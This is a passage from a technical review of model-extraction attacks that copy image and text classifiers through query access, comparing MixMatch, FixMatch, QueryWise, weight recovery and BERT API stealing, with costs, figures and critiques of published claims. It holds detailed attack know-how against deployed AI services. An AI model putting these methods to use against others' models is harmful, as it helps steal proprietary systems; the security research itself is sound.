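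Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 test set, in which most easy images lay inside dense clusters and most hard ones in the sparse regions at the edges. They drew the map from the classifier's own logits, so images that the classifier was unsure about would naturally appear between clusters. The map is therefore not independent evidence of where the data is dense.

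Hard images were also more likely to be misclassified. For MobileNet, a small network, 41% of the test images fell into the easiest of ten groups, and it classified 99.88% of those correctly. Another 7% fell into the hardest group, and it classified only 55.27% of those correctly. Mostly the same images were hard for different networks. The correlation between hardness scores was 0.78 for two separately trained ResNet-18s and about 0.77 for pairs of networks with different architectures.

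Sadeghzadeh and colleagues then copied a ResNet-18 victim that was 94.36% accurate on CIFAR-10, using four attacks with 50,000 queries each. For every surrogate, fidelity fell as the images got harder. Fidelity was also much lower on images the victim had misclassified than on those it got right. In the two easiest groups, the surrogates never correctly classified an image the victim had got wrong, but in the harder groups they sometimes did, and more often as hardness rose.

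Low agreement on the victim's errors is partly unavoidable, because the surrogate has to pick the same one of nine wrong classes.

None of the four attacks used MixMatch. Two generated synthetic images from a small set of real ones, and two used public photographs from other datasets. The best surrogate had an accuracy of 79.86% and a fidelity of 81.36%, so it copied more of the victim's errors than it corrected, unlike the surrogates of Sanyal and colleagues. A surrogate can therefore correct some errors without semi-supervised training. Agreement probably also falls on hard images with MixMatch, since the pool gives little guidance for those images, but this experiment did not test that.

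### How much training runs differ

Even an attacker with the victim's training data and exact procedure would not get an identical network, because starting parameters and data order vary between runs. A graphics card can also add the same numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow over many training steps.

Jagielski and colleagues measured these effects on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They used ordinary supervised training and controlled the starting parameters and the data order separately, with ten runs per setting. They then measured agreement on the test set, on test images altered to cause errors, and on images made of random pixels:

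| Held fixed | Ordinary images | Altered images | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting parameters only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

On ordinary images, holding both sources of randomness fixed raised agreement by only 0.3 points, so differences in the graphics card's arithmetic were enough to produce almost as much disagreement as completely different random choices. On altered images, it raised agreement by 6.5 points, but the models still disagreed on more than a quarter of the images.

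These networks were about 90% accurate, so two of them would have agreed on only about 81% of the test images if their errors had been independent. They agreed on 93.4%, which means that two such networks gave the same wrong answer on between 34% and 67% of the images that a given network got wrong. This range is a useful comparison for extraction because it suggests what share of a victim's errors a rerun of its own training would reproduce.

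The disagreements were mostly on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues used several measures to rank the test images by how typical they were of their class. When the images were ranked by either of the two measures that best predicted agreement, nearly all of the 90 trained networks gave the same answer on roughly the most typical half of the images.

They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. That limit may hold for their setup, but it does not hold in general. Their MixMatch surrogate reached 97.61% fidelity on SVHN. The two models' accuracies there guaranteed that they would agree on at least 94.43% of the test images, however random the training was. In a preliminary experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the dataset behind the 93.4% figure, a different training method raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%.

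The limit on agreement therefore depends on how accurate the networks are and how they were trained. MixMatch could raise it if the unlabelled pool leads different runs towards the same boundaries, or lower it if training amplifies early random differences in the guessed labels. Testing this would require rerunning MixMatch on the same answers from the victim, changing only the random choices.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theoretical result on deep networks with random weights. For a broad class of learning methods that includes gradient descent, the number of examples needed to copy such a network grows exponentially with its depth. This is a reason not to expect perfect copies in general, but it gives little indication of the limit for a real victim, because a trained image classifier has far more regular structure than a random network.

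### Altered images and smoother boundaries

An attacker who wants to find images that fool the victim needs a surrogate that agrees with it close to the boundaries. MixMatch may make this harder. When Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's emotion-recognition service using the FER+ photographs, MixMatch raised ordinary fidelity at every query budget but lowered adversarial fidelity:

| Queries | Adversarial fidelity, ordinary training | Adversarial fidelity, MixMatch | Change | Change in ordinary fidelity |
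|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.16% ± 0.45 | 16.62% ± 0.74 | −1.54 | +8.32 |
| 512 | 16.49% ± 0.22 | 16.05% ± 1.20 | −0.44 | +7.30 |
| 1,024 | 17.26% ± 1.60 | 16.07% ± 0.67 | −1.19 | +5.36 |
| 2,048 | 18.59% ± 0.61 | 15.70% ± 1.07 | −2.89 | +2.66 |

Liang and colleagues attribute the loss to MixUp. A victim's decision boundary may bend sharply around a photograph, so that a small change moves the photograph into another class. MixUp trains the surrogate to change its predictions gradually, which tends to smooth out such bends. The surrogate may then agree with the victim on the original photograph but not on the altered one.

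This is plausible but untested, because no MixMatch surrogate was trained without MixUp. The evidence for the loss itself is also limited. At 512 and 1,024 queries, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and the comparison covers only one service and one dataset.

It is also unclear which model the images were altered to fool. They write in one place that it was the victim and in another that it was the surrogate. If it was the surrogate, the two training methods were tested on different images, and the scores may partly reflect which images were harder to match.

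More queries to the service did not solve the problem either. With ordinary training, increasing the number of labelled photographs from 256 to the full attack set raised fidelity from 41.41% to 63.20%, but adversarial fidelity rose only from 18.16% to 18.57%.

An attacker could try to learn more about the service's boundaries by sending it altered photographs. Liang and colleagues tested this with PGD and CW, two standard ways of altering images. They conclude that it consistently improves adversarial fidelity, but it lowered fidelity in some of their tests. Against Amazon with 2,048 queries on FER+, PGD raised adversarial fidelity from 17.87% to 19.46%, but CW lowered it to 17.28%. Against Face++ with 1,024 queries on another set of faces, both methods lowered it, from 18.58% to 16.57% and 17.15%.

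### Training on more than the answers

An attacker could get closer to the victim by matching how its answers change as well as the answers themselves. The training method that reached 96.5% on Fashion-MNIST does this by matching *gradients*, which describe how the outputs respond to a small change in each pixel. In the notation used above for the victim $f$ and the surrogate $s_\theta$, it minimises

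$$\sum_{n} H\big(f(x_n), s_\theta(x_n)\big) + \alpha \big\|\nabla_x f(x_n) - \nabla_x s_\theta(x_n)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\alpha$ here sets the weight on the gradients. Two models can both call a photograph a cat but become less certain at different rates as it changes. The second term penalises that difference, so the surrogate learns something about the victim's behaviour around each queried image.

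The method needs the victim's gradients, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't return. Jagielski and colleagues present the 1.5-point gain as preliminary and leave removing this requirement to later work.

### Calculating the weights

The most complete answer to the fidelity problem is to calculate the victim's weights instead of training a surrogate to imitate its answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this for small networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks. Such a network computes its logits as

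$$O(x) = A^{(1)}\,\text{ReLU}\big(A^{(0)}x + B^{(0)}\big) + B^{(1)}$$

The matrices $A^{(0)}$ and $A^{(1)}$ hold the weights of the two layers, and $B^{(0)}$ and $B^{(1)}$ are constants called biases. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden neuron therefore either is off or contributes a straight-line function of the input, and the output has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

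The network $O(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ has two inputs and one neuron. Its output is 0 when the neuron is off and $6x_1 - 3x_2 - 3$ when it is on. The slopes change from $(0, 0)$ to $(6, -3)$ where the neuron turns on, which shows that its incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Their absolute size is still unknown, but it doesn't matter because the outgoing weight can compensate for it.

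A larger network has many neurons, so the attack proceeds in four stages:

1. It varies the input along a straight line and looks for the kinks. If a stretch of the line contains a single kink, a few queries near the two ends give the slopes on either side, and the kink lies where the two straight lines meet.
2. At each kink it measures how the slopes change in every input direction. The other neurons behave the same on both sides of the kink, so the change isolates one neuron's incoming weights, up to a common sign.
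3. It determines the sign with queries that change the input of one hidden neuron at a time.
4. With the first layer known, it solves for the second layer with least squares, a standard way of fitting linear equations.

On MNIST, the copies of networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters agreed with their victims on all 10,000 test images, and the copies of networks with 100,000 parameters agreed on 99.98%. The attack needed about 150,000 queries for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest. At ten cents per query, that would cost about $15,000 and $120,000. The number of queries depends on the size of the network, not the difficulty of the task.

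Larger networks were harder to copy because roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong, and a single wrong weight led to a wrong bias that affected every later calculation. Jagielski and colleagues reduced this problem with a hybrid method that keeps the recovered first-layer weights and uses training to correct the biases and fit the second layer. With about 4.8 million queries, it reached 99.31% fidelity on a network with 400,000 parameters. In their tests of the hybrid copies, every altered image that fooled the copy also fooled the victim.

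Direct recovery also copied poor classifiers almost perfectly. The CIFAR-10 victims in this experiment were only 29% to 46% accurate, but the copies of victims with fewer than 200,000 parameters agreed with them on every test image, including those the victims got wrong. The MixMatch surrogate for the medium victim of Sanyal and colleagues was far more accurate than these networks but agreed with its victim on only 78% of the test images.

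The method cannot replace MixMatch because it requires the victim to return raw logits with 64-bit precision and the attacker to know that the victim has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It also sends constructed inputs that need not resemble photographs. According to Jagielski and colleagues, altering or limiting the victim's outputs, or detecting unusual queries, would stop it.

To extend the method to deeper networks, the attacker would have to work out which layer each kink came from, control the inputs to neurons that receive only the outputs of other neurons, and keep small numerical errors in one layer from growing in the next. The 28-layer victims in the MixMatch experiments were therefore far too deep for this attack.

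### High fidelity without equivalence

Two models can agree on every input in a test set and still differ elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, a small network whose output is zero except when $k$ chosen input features all fall within narrow ranges. If each feature can take $p$ values, the network gives a non-zero output on only a fraction $p^{-k}$ of all inputs. For three pixels with 256 values each, that is about one input in 17 million.

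A copy that always outputs zero would match this network on almost any test set, and an attacker might need about $p^k$ queries to discover the difference. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

Real classifiers are not built to hide a difference this way, but the Fashion-MNIST networks also agreed far less often on altered and random images than on ordinary ones. An attacker who needs labels for ordinary photographs may never encounter such images, but for one preparing altered images, the 93.4% agreement on ordinary ones would greatly overstate how well the surrogate predicts the victim's response.

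## Other unlabelled data and other semi-supervised methods

The MixMatch tests by Jagielski and colleagues favoured the attacker because the unlabelled pool was the victim's own training set. Every photograph in it belonged to one of the victim's ten classes, and in CIFAR-10 the classes were equally common. An attacker who collects photographs from the web can't count on either condition.

### Photographs of things the victim does not know

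Suppose the pool contains bicycles, but the victim's only classes are cat, dog and truck. The surrogate's average prediction for a bicycle might be $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, which MixMatch sharpens to about $(0.11, 0.24, 0.66)$. The probabilities of the three classes must sum to 1, so the guessed label can't be "none of these", and training pushes the surrogate towards classifying the bicycle as a truck.

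*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) measured how unlabelled images from outside the labelled classes affect ordinary semi-supervised learning. The task was to distinguish the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 with 400 true labels per class. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were animals and how many were vehicles. When enough were vehicles, some methods did worse than a network trained on the labelled images alone. *RealMix* (2019) repeated the test with MixMatch, which beat this labelled-only baseline when the mismatch was small but did far worse than the baseline when three or all four of the unlabelled classes were vehicles. The paper's own method, also called RealMix, was less affected by the mismatch because it masks unlabelled images that seem to belong to no known class.

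An attacker can't easily check for this problem in advance. *MixMOOD* (2020) points out that nobody can formally verify whether two datasets match, and studies measures of dissimilarity between datasets as a practical way to choose unlabelled data.

The labelled images in these experiments all showed animals, whereas in extraction an attacker usually draws queries from the same mixed pool as the unlabelled images, and the victim assigns one of its own classes even to a bicycle. The labelled and unlabelled images then match each other, but neither set matches the photographs on which the surrogate will be tested. The attacker uses queries on bicycles, whose labels help little in learning the boundary between cats and dogs.

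The victim's labels may also be unevenly spread across the classes. If the victim labels most unfamiliar objects "truck", the surrogate gets few training examples of the other classes and becomes more likely to guess "truck" as well.

### How much the task matters

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested how well an attacker can copy a victim with images from the wrong source. They used plain distillation, with the victim returning probabilities for up to 50,000 different images. These were the surrogates' accuracies on the victims' own tasks:

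| Images sent to the victim | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5% accurate) | SVHN victim (96.2% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits only | – | 96.1% |
| SVHN for the CIFAR-10 victim, CIFAR-10 for the SVHN victim | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random pixels | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The SVHN victim could be copied well with almost any data. Photographs of animals and vehicles worked nearly as well as photographs of house numbers, and leaving out half the digits made almost no difference. The CIFAR-10 victim could be copied well only with similar photographs. CIFAR-100 worked because both datasets come from the same larger collection, but a surrogate trained on house numbers scored 29 points below the victim, and one trained on random pixels did no better than guessing. Truong and colleagues suggest that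 classifying digits is an easier task, for which a network can learn adequate features from almost any input.

The table's results come from distillation, not MixMatch, so they don't show how well MixMatch would work with each pool. The victim labelled every image in these experiments, whereas an attacker using MixMatch with only 250 of the victim's labels would have to guess nearly all of them. The guessed labels are unlikely to be more informative than the victim's. For a task like CIFAR-10, a badly matched pool would therefore probably limit MixMatch at least as much as it limited distillation.

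An attacker with no suitable photographs could generate images instead. Truong and colleagues trained a generator to produce images on which the surrogate's and victim's outputs differ. Their surrogate reached about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 92% of the victim's accuracy. MixMatch achieved roughly the same accuracy with 250 queries and the victim's training images, but the generator method took 20 million queries, which would cost two million dollars at ten cents each.

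### FixMatch on the half-hidden animal

FixMatch, a 2020 method whose inventors include Berthelot and Carlini, handles doubtful guesses differently from MixMatch. It predicts the class of one mildly altered version of an unlabelled image and ignores the image for that step unless the top probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, commonly 0.95. If the prediction passes, FixMatch turns it into a hard label $\hat{q}_b$ and trains the surrogate to give that label for a strongly altered version of the same image. With $q_b$ as the prediction for the mild version, the loss over $B_u$ unlabelled images is

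$$\frac{1}{B_u}\sum_{b=1}^{B_u} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_i q_{b,i} \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_{\text{model}}(y \mid \text{Strong}(u_b); \theta)\big)$$

In the earlier example of the animal behind the sofa, suppose the surrogate predicts $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ for a mildly altered version of the image early in training. MixMatch would average this with a second prediction, sharpen the average to $(0.747, 0.154, 0.099)$ and train on the result. FixMatch would skip the image because the highest probability, 0.6, is below its threshold.

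Later, the surrogate predicts $(0.97, 0.02, 0.01)$. FixMatch now sets the label to $(1, 0, 0)$ and trains the surrogate on a heavily distorted version of the photograph, perhaps with odd colours and a tilted frame. If the surrogate gives "cat" only 0.70 for that version, the loss is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$, and training increases that probability. MixMatch would have set almost the same target, since sharpening raises 0.97 to more than 0.999, but it would have used a mildly altered version blended with another photograph.

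The threshold filters out wrong predictions only when the surrogate's confidence is low. If the surrogate assigns a 97% probability of "cat" to an image of a dog, FixMatch treats "cat" as certain. An image of a bicycle that scores 0.97 for "truck" also passes.

### Army of Thieves: guessing after the budget is spent

Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Army of Thieves*, adapted FixMatch for an attacker whose pool has no special connection to the victim. They trained four ResNet-34 victims, one each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CUBS-200 (bird species), and drew queries from the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. The victims returned hard labels. The attacker could make 30,000 queries and used 3,000 of them for validation.

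The surrogate was a group of five different networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, with predictions decided by majority vote. Over ten rounds, the attacker queried the images on which the five were most uncertain or disagreed most. After the query budget ran out, the group labelled any of the remaining 1.25 million images for which all five networks predicted the same class with at least 90% confidence and at least four made the same prediction when the image was mirrored. One passage in the paper instead requires all five to make the same prediction on the mirrored image. The attacker then trained the networks on strongly altered versions of these images together with the queried ones.

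The results allow a direct reading of what this last stage added. The table gives the group's fidelity before and after it, for two ways of choosing queries:

| Victim | Queries chosen by average uncertainty | Queries chosen by disagreement | Most images the stage could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.97% → 83.62% | 83.82% → 84.12% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.90% → 51.76% | 47.95% → 49.85% | 10,000 |
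| Caltech-256 | 64.92% → 63.03% | 66.10% → 63.78% | 25,600 |
| CUBS-200 | 41.68% → 42.19% | 36.46% → 33.58% | 20,000 |

On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.3 to 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, as the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. The last column suggests that the gain was small because the stage added few images. Jindal and colleagues accepted at most 100 self-labelled images per class, so for CIFAR-10 the stage could add at most 1,000 images to the 27,000 that the victim had already labelled. By contrast, MixMatch with 250 queries has about 200 unlabelled images for every labelled one.

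The stage hurt performance on Caltech-256. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, because the group was confident about a few classes, selected many images for those, and forgot some of what it had learned about the rest. They show that on CUBS-200 the classes the victim predicted most often were also the ones the group selected most often. The cap of 100 limits the number of images selected for common classes but doesn't add any for rare ones.

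The group reached 84% fidelity to its CIFAR-10 victim with 27,000 training answers about ImageNet photographs. Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch surrogate reached 88.79% with 250 answers about the victim's own training images. The victims and networks differ, but given the hundredfold difference in queries, the choice of image pool probably mattered substantially.

The experiment also suggests that fidelity can be a poor guide to a copy's usefulness for reconnaissance. EfficientNet-B2, one of the five networks, agreed with the CIFAR-10 victim on 87.12% of test images, while the ResNet-34 agreed on about 75%. But 97.64% of the altered images that fooled the ResNet-34 also fooled the victim, compared with 54.81% for EfficientNet-B2. The ResNet-34 had the same architecture as the victim, and this seems to have mattered more for fooling the victim than agreement on unaltered images.

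### Copying an ultrasound classifier

Raj and colleagues designed the semi-supervised method QueryWise for attackers who can't get data like the victim's. Their main victim classifies gallbladder ultrasound images and was trained on 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker's pool came from a different public dataset of gallbladder ultrasounds, with 15,800 frames from 64 videos. The attacker queried the victim for hard labels on 5,000 frames, kept 500 for validation, and left the other 10,800 unlabelled.

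The images in the pool look like the victim's, but the mix of cases is very different. Malignant cases make up 21% of the victim's dataset, while 78% of the frames in the pool come from videos of malignant cases. Neighbouring frames of a video also tend to be nearly identical, so the leftover frames probably add less variety than you would expect from their number.

QueryWise trains three copies of a network:

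1. The *anchor* learns only from the victim's answers and then stays fixed.
2. The *student*, which becomes the surrogate, learns from the answers, from the anchor and from the teacher.
3. The *teacher* starts as a copy of the anchor and slowly follows the student. After each batch its parameters become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the student's.

On queried images, the student's loss gives a weight of 0.6 to the victim's hard label and 0.4 to the anchor's softened probabilities. On the other images, it gives equal weight to the anchor's and the teacher's probabilities, and counts an image only if the anchor's top probability exceeds 0.95. The fixed anchor, which has no counterpart in MixMatch, stops the student from drifting far from the victim's labels, while the teacher lets the targets improve during training.

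QueryWise handles the skewed classes with *logit adjustment*. In its usual form, this adds the logarithm of each class's share of the labels to that class's logit during training and leaves it out at test time. If 90% of the labels are "malignant" and 10% "benign", the offsets are about $-0.11$ and $-2.30$. To reach the same training probability for "benign", the student must then give it a raw score about 2.2 higher than it would without the offsets, which counteracts the bias toward the common class.

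The victim was 90.16% accurate. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results were:

| Queries and training | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random, supervised | 66.39% | 71.31% |
| Random, FixMatch | 65.57% | 66.39% |
| Random, QueryWise | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| Greedy k-centre, supervised | 71.31% | 68.85% |
| Greedy k-centre, QueryWise | 72.95% | 80.33% |

With FixMatch, the copy was worse than one trained without the leftover frames. QueryWise raised fidelity by 3.3 points with random queries and by 11.5 with queries chosen for coverage. These figures need some caution because the test set may be small. The paper doesn't give its size, but the percentages fit 122 images, which would mean that FixMatch lost six matches and QueryWise gained four and fourteen. With three other architectures and random queries, QueryWise would have gained one to six matches. Raj and colleagues did not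 remove the anchor, the teacher or the logit adjustment one at a time, so we can't tell which of them helped.

They highlight that their best surrogate reached 77.05% accuracy, compared with 70.00% and 68.30% for two radiologists. The surrogate was still 13 points less accurate than the victim model.

A second test copied a classifier of lung ultrasound images, again with 5,000 queries. QueryWise raised fidelity from 70.59% to 71.22% but lowered accuracy from 65.97% to 63.87%. The correction for class imbalance did not help the COVID-19 class, which most needed it, and accuracy on those images fell from 40.13% to 33.12%.

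The choice of queries seems to matter more here than in MixMatch extraction with the victim's own images, where Dziedzic and colleagues found a negligible effect. On all six sets of natural images that Raj and colleagues tried, QueryWise did better with greedy k-centre queries than with random ones. On MNIST, for example, fidelity was 86.01% with k-centre queries and 80.08% with random ones. This may be because a random sample from a poorly matched pool can miss whole classes, which is less likely when the queries are spread out.

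### Learning from the pool without guessing classes

An attacker can also train on unlabelled images without guessing their classes, so wrong guesses cannot spread. Jagielski and colleagues tried this in their ImageNet experiment with a *rotation loss*. The surrogate receives each image upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second output predicts the rotation. The correct rotation is always known, and predicting it requires features that help recognise objects, such as which way up a dog stands, which the class output also uses.

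The attacker queried about 130,000 ImageNet photographs and left over a million unlabelled. The rotation loss raised a 50-layer ResNet's top-five accuracy from 82.71% to 82.76% and its top-five fidelity from 84.18% to 84.73%. It raised the 200-layer version's accuracy from 84.81% to 86.17% and its fidelity from 86.36% to 88.16%. Jagielski and colleagues note that this larger gain is comparable to the gain from using the victim's labels instead of ImageNet's. They don't explain why the smaller network benefited so little. The larger one may have had more spare capacity for the rotation task, or overfitting the queried images may have hurt it more.

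*Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks*, a doctoral thesis by Genç (2024), builds on SimCLR, a stronger technique that trains a network to give two altered versions of one photograph similar internal representations and different photographs different ones. Zhao and colleagues had already applied *self-supervised learning*, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, to model extraction in 2023. Genç first trains a network this way on the whole pool, then fine-tunes it on the victim's hard labels. The resulting surrogate labels the rest of the pool, using its own predictions where it is confident and similarity to labelled images where it isn't.

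The CIFAR-10 victim was 94.40% accurate. The surrogate's accuracy after each addition shows where the improvement came from:

| Queries | Victim's answers only | With SimCLR | With SimCLR and guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 48.78% | 84.95% | 86.00% |
| 1,000 | 68.99% | 88.90% | 90.35% |
| 4,000 | 83.93% | 91.01% | 91.93% |

At 250 queries, SimCLR added 36 points and the guessed labels added one. At 4,000 queries, raising the confidence threshold to 0.98 increased the share of correct guessed labels from 92.82% to 98.34%, but the surrogate trained on them improved only from 91.18% to 91.48%. Most images that pass a high threshold are ones the surrogate could already classify.

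The queries in that table came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which the victim had never seen, and Genç measured accuracy on the remaining 6,000 test images. When the queries came from the victim's training set instead, accuracy was 87.68%, 90.36% and 92.50%. Querying the victim's training images helped by at most 1.7 points, which suggests that this part of the standard test inflates accuracy only slightly. In both cases, the unlabelled pool consisted of the victim's training images.

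MixMatch was more accurate than Genç's method at all three query budgets, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, although Genç claims to outperform it. Genç bases the claim on how far each surrogate's accuracy falls below its own victim's, using MixMatch figures from Jagielski and colleagues. Their victim was 95.75% accurate. Genç's was less accurate, which makes the gap smaller. Genç makes no such comparison on SVHN, where his surrogate reached 80.29% with 1,000 queries and the MixMatch surrogate reached 96.87%.

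The thesis makes a better case on computing time. After the SimCLR training, everything from the first query to the finished surrogate took 8 to 11 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker who can download a SimCLR network also skips most of that training, which takes the most computing time.

Genç did this in a test on chest X-rays, starting from a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet. The victim was trained on a large American hospital dataset, while the attacker used X-rays of young children from Guangzhou. With 600 queries, the surrogate detected pneumonia with 85.73% accuracy, and adding guessed labels for the other 4,616 images raised this to 88.78%. Guessing labels helped more here than on CIFAR-10, even though the images came from a different source than the victim's. But the test images came from the same source as the pool, so the surrogate was not tested across a change of source,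 unlike Raj and colleagues' surrogate. The queries were also half pneumonia and half normal, which an attacker without true labels could not arrange.

### Starting from pretrained vision models

Victims now often start from large pretrained networks too. *Examining the Threat Landscape* compares seven victims and four surrogates on three datasets and finds that victims built on such networks are easier to copy. On CIFAR-10, victims built on stronger models were more accurate, and they agreed more often with their copies when the surrogate was a large pretrained model. Some of that agreement follows from accuracy alone, but the paper's warning to owners still holds because choosing a more accurate victim did not make copying harder.

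Other recent work uses pretrained models to create the unlabelled pool. *StolenLoRA* (2025) attacks classifiers adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the large model unchanged. The attacker uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with help from a language model to produce pictures suited to the victim's task. The attacker then queries the victim with the pictures on which predictions are uncertain and repeatedly refines the labels of the rest, so this is semi-supervised extraction with a generated pool. *DiMEx* (2026) also draws its queries from a pretrained image generator, because a generator trained from scratch produces only noise at first and wastes the early queries.

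If the generated pictures resemble the victim's data, they could give MixMatch the well-matched pool it needs. No published work seems to have tested this, or MixMatch extraction that starts from a pretrained surrogate. The nearest evidence comes from the pretrained surrogates of Jindal and colleagues and of Raj and colleagues, which gained far less from unlabelled images than MixMatch did in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Their unlabelled images also matched the victim's data less closely, so pretraining may explain little of the difference.

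### Text

There also seems to be no published MixMatch-type extraction of a language model, although one could have gone unnoticed. One step of the method, averaging two inputs, doesn't transfer directly to text. A photograph is a grid of numbers, so the average of two photographs is also an image. A sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the numbers a program uses to store those words are arbitrary. If "cat" is entry 500 and "truck" is entry 900, entry 700 may be "although", which isn't halfway between them in meaning.

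An attacker could instead average the surrogate's word vectors, since the surrogate is the attacker's own model and the blend never has to be sent to the victim. Mild alterations are harder to find for text than for images. Shifting a photograph of a dog by four pixels doesn't change its label, but deleting one word can turn "not good" into "good". If the victim writes text instead of choosing a class, its answers are sequences of words, and averaging two of them does not produce another answer.

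Attacks on text models have relied on pretraining instead. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied victims built on BERT, a pretrained language model, using a surrogate that also started from a pretrained model. Even random sequences of words, arranged to suit the task, worked as queries, and a copy only slightly worse than the victim cost a few hundred dollars. Pretraining had already given the surrogate much of what it would otherwise have had to learn about language from an unlabelled pool.

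*MeaeQ* (2023) uses a large pool of public text to choose queries. It filters the text for relevance to the victim model's task, groups similar passages and sends the victim a representative selection. It outperformed earlier attacks at small query budgets on four text-classification datasets.
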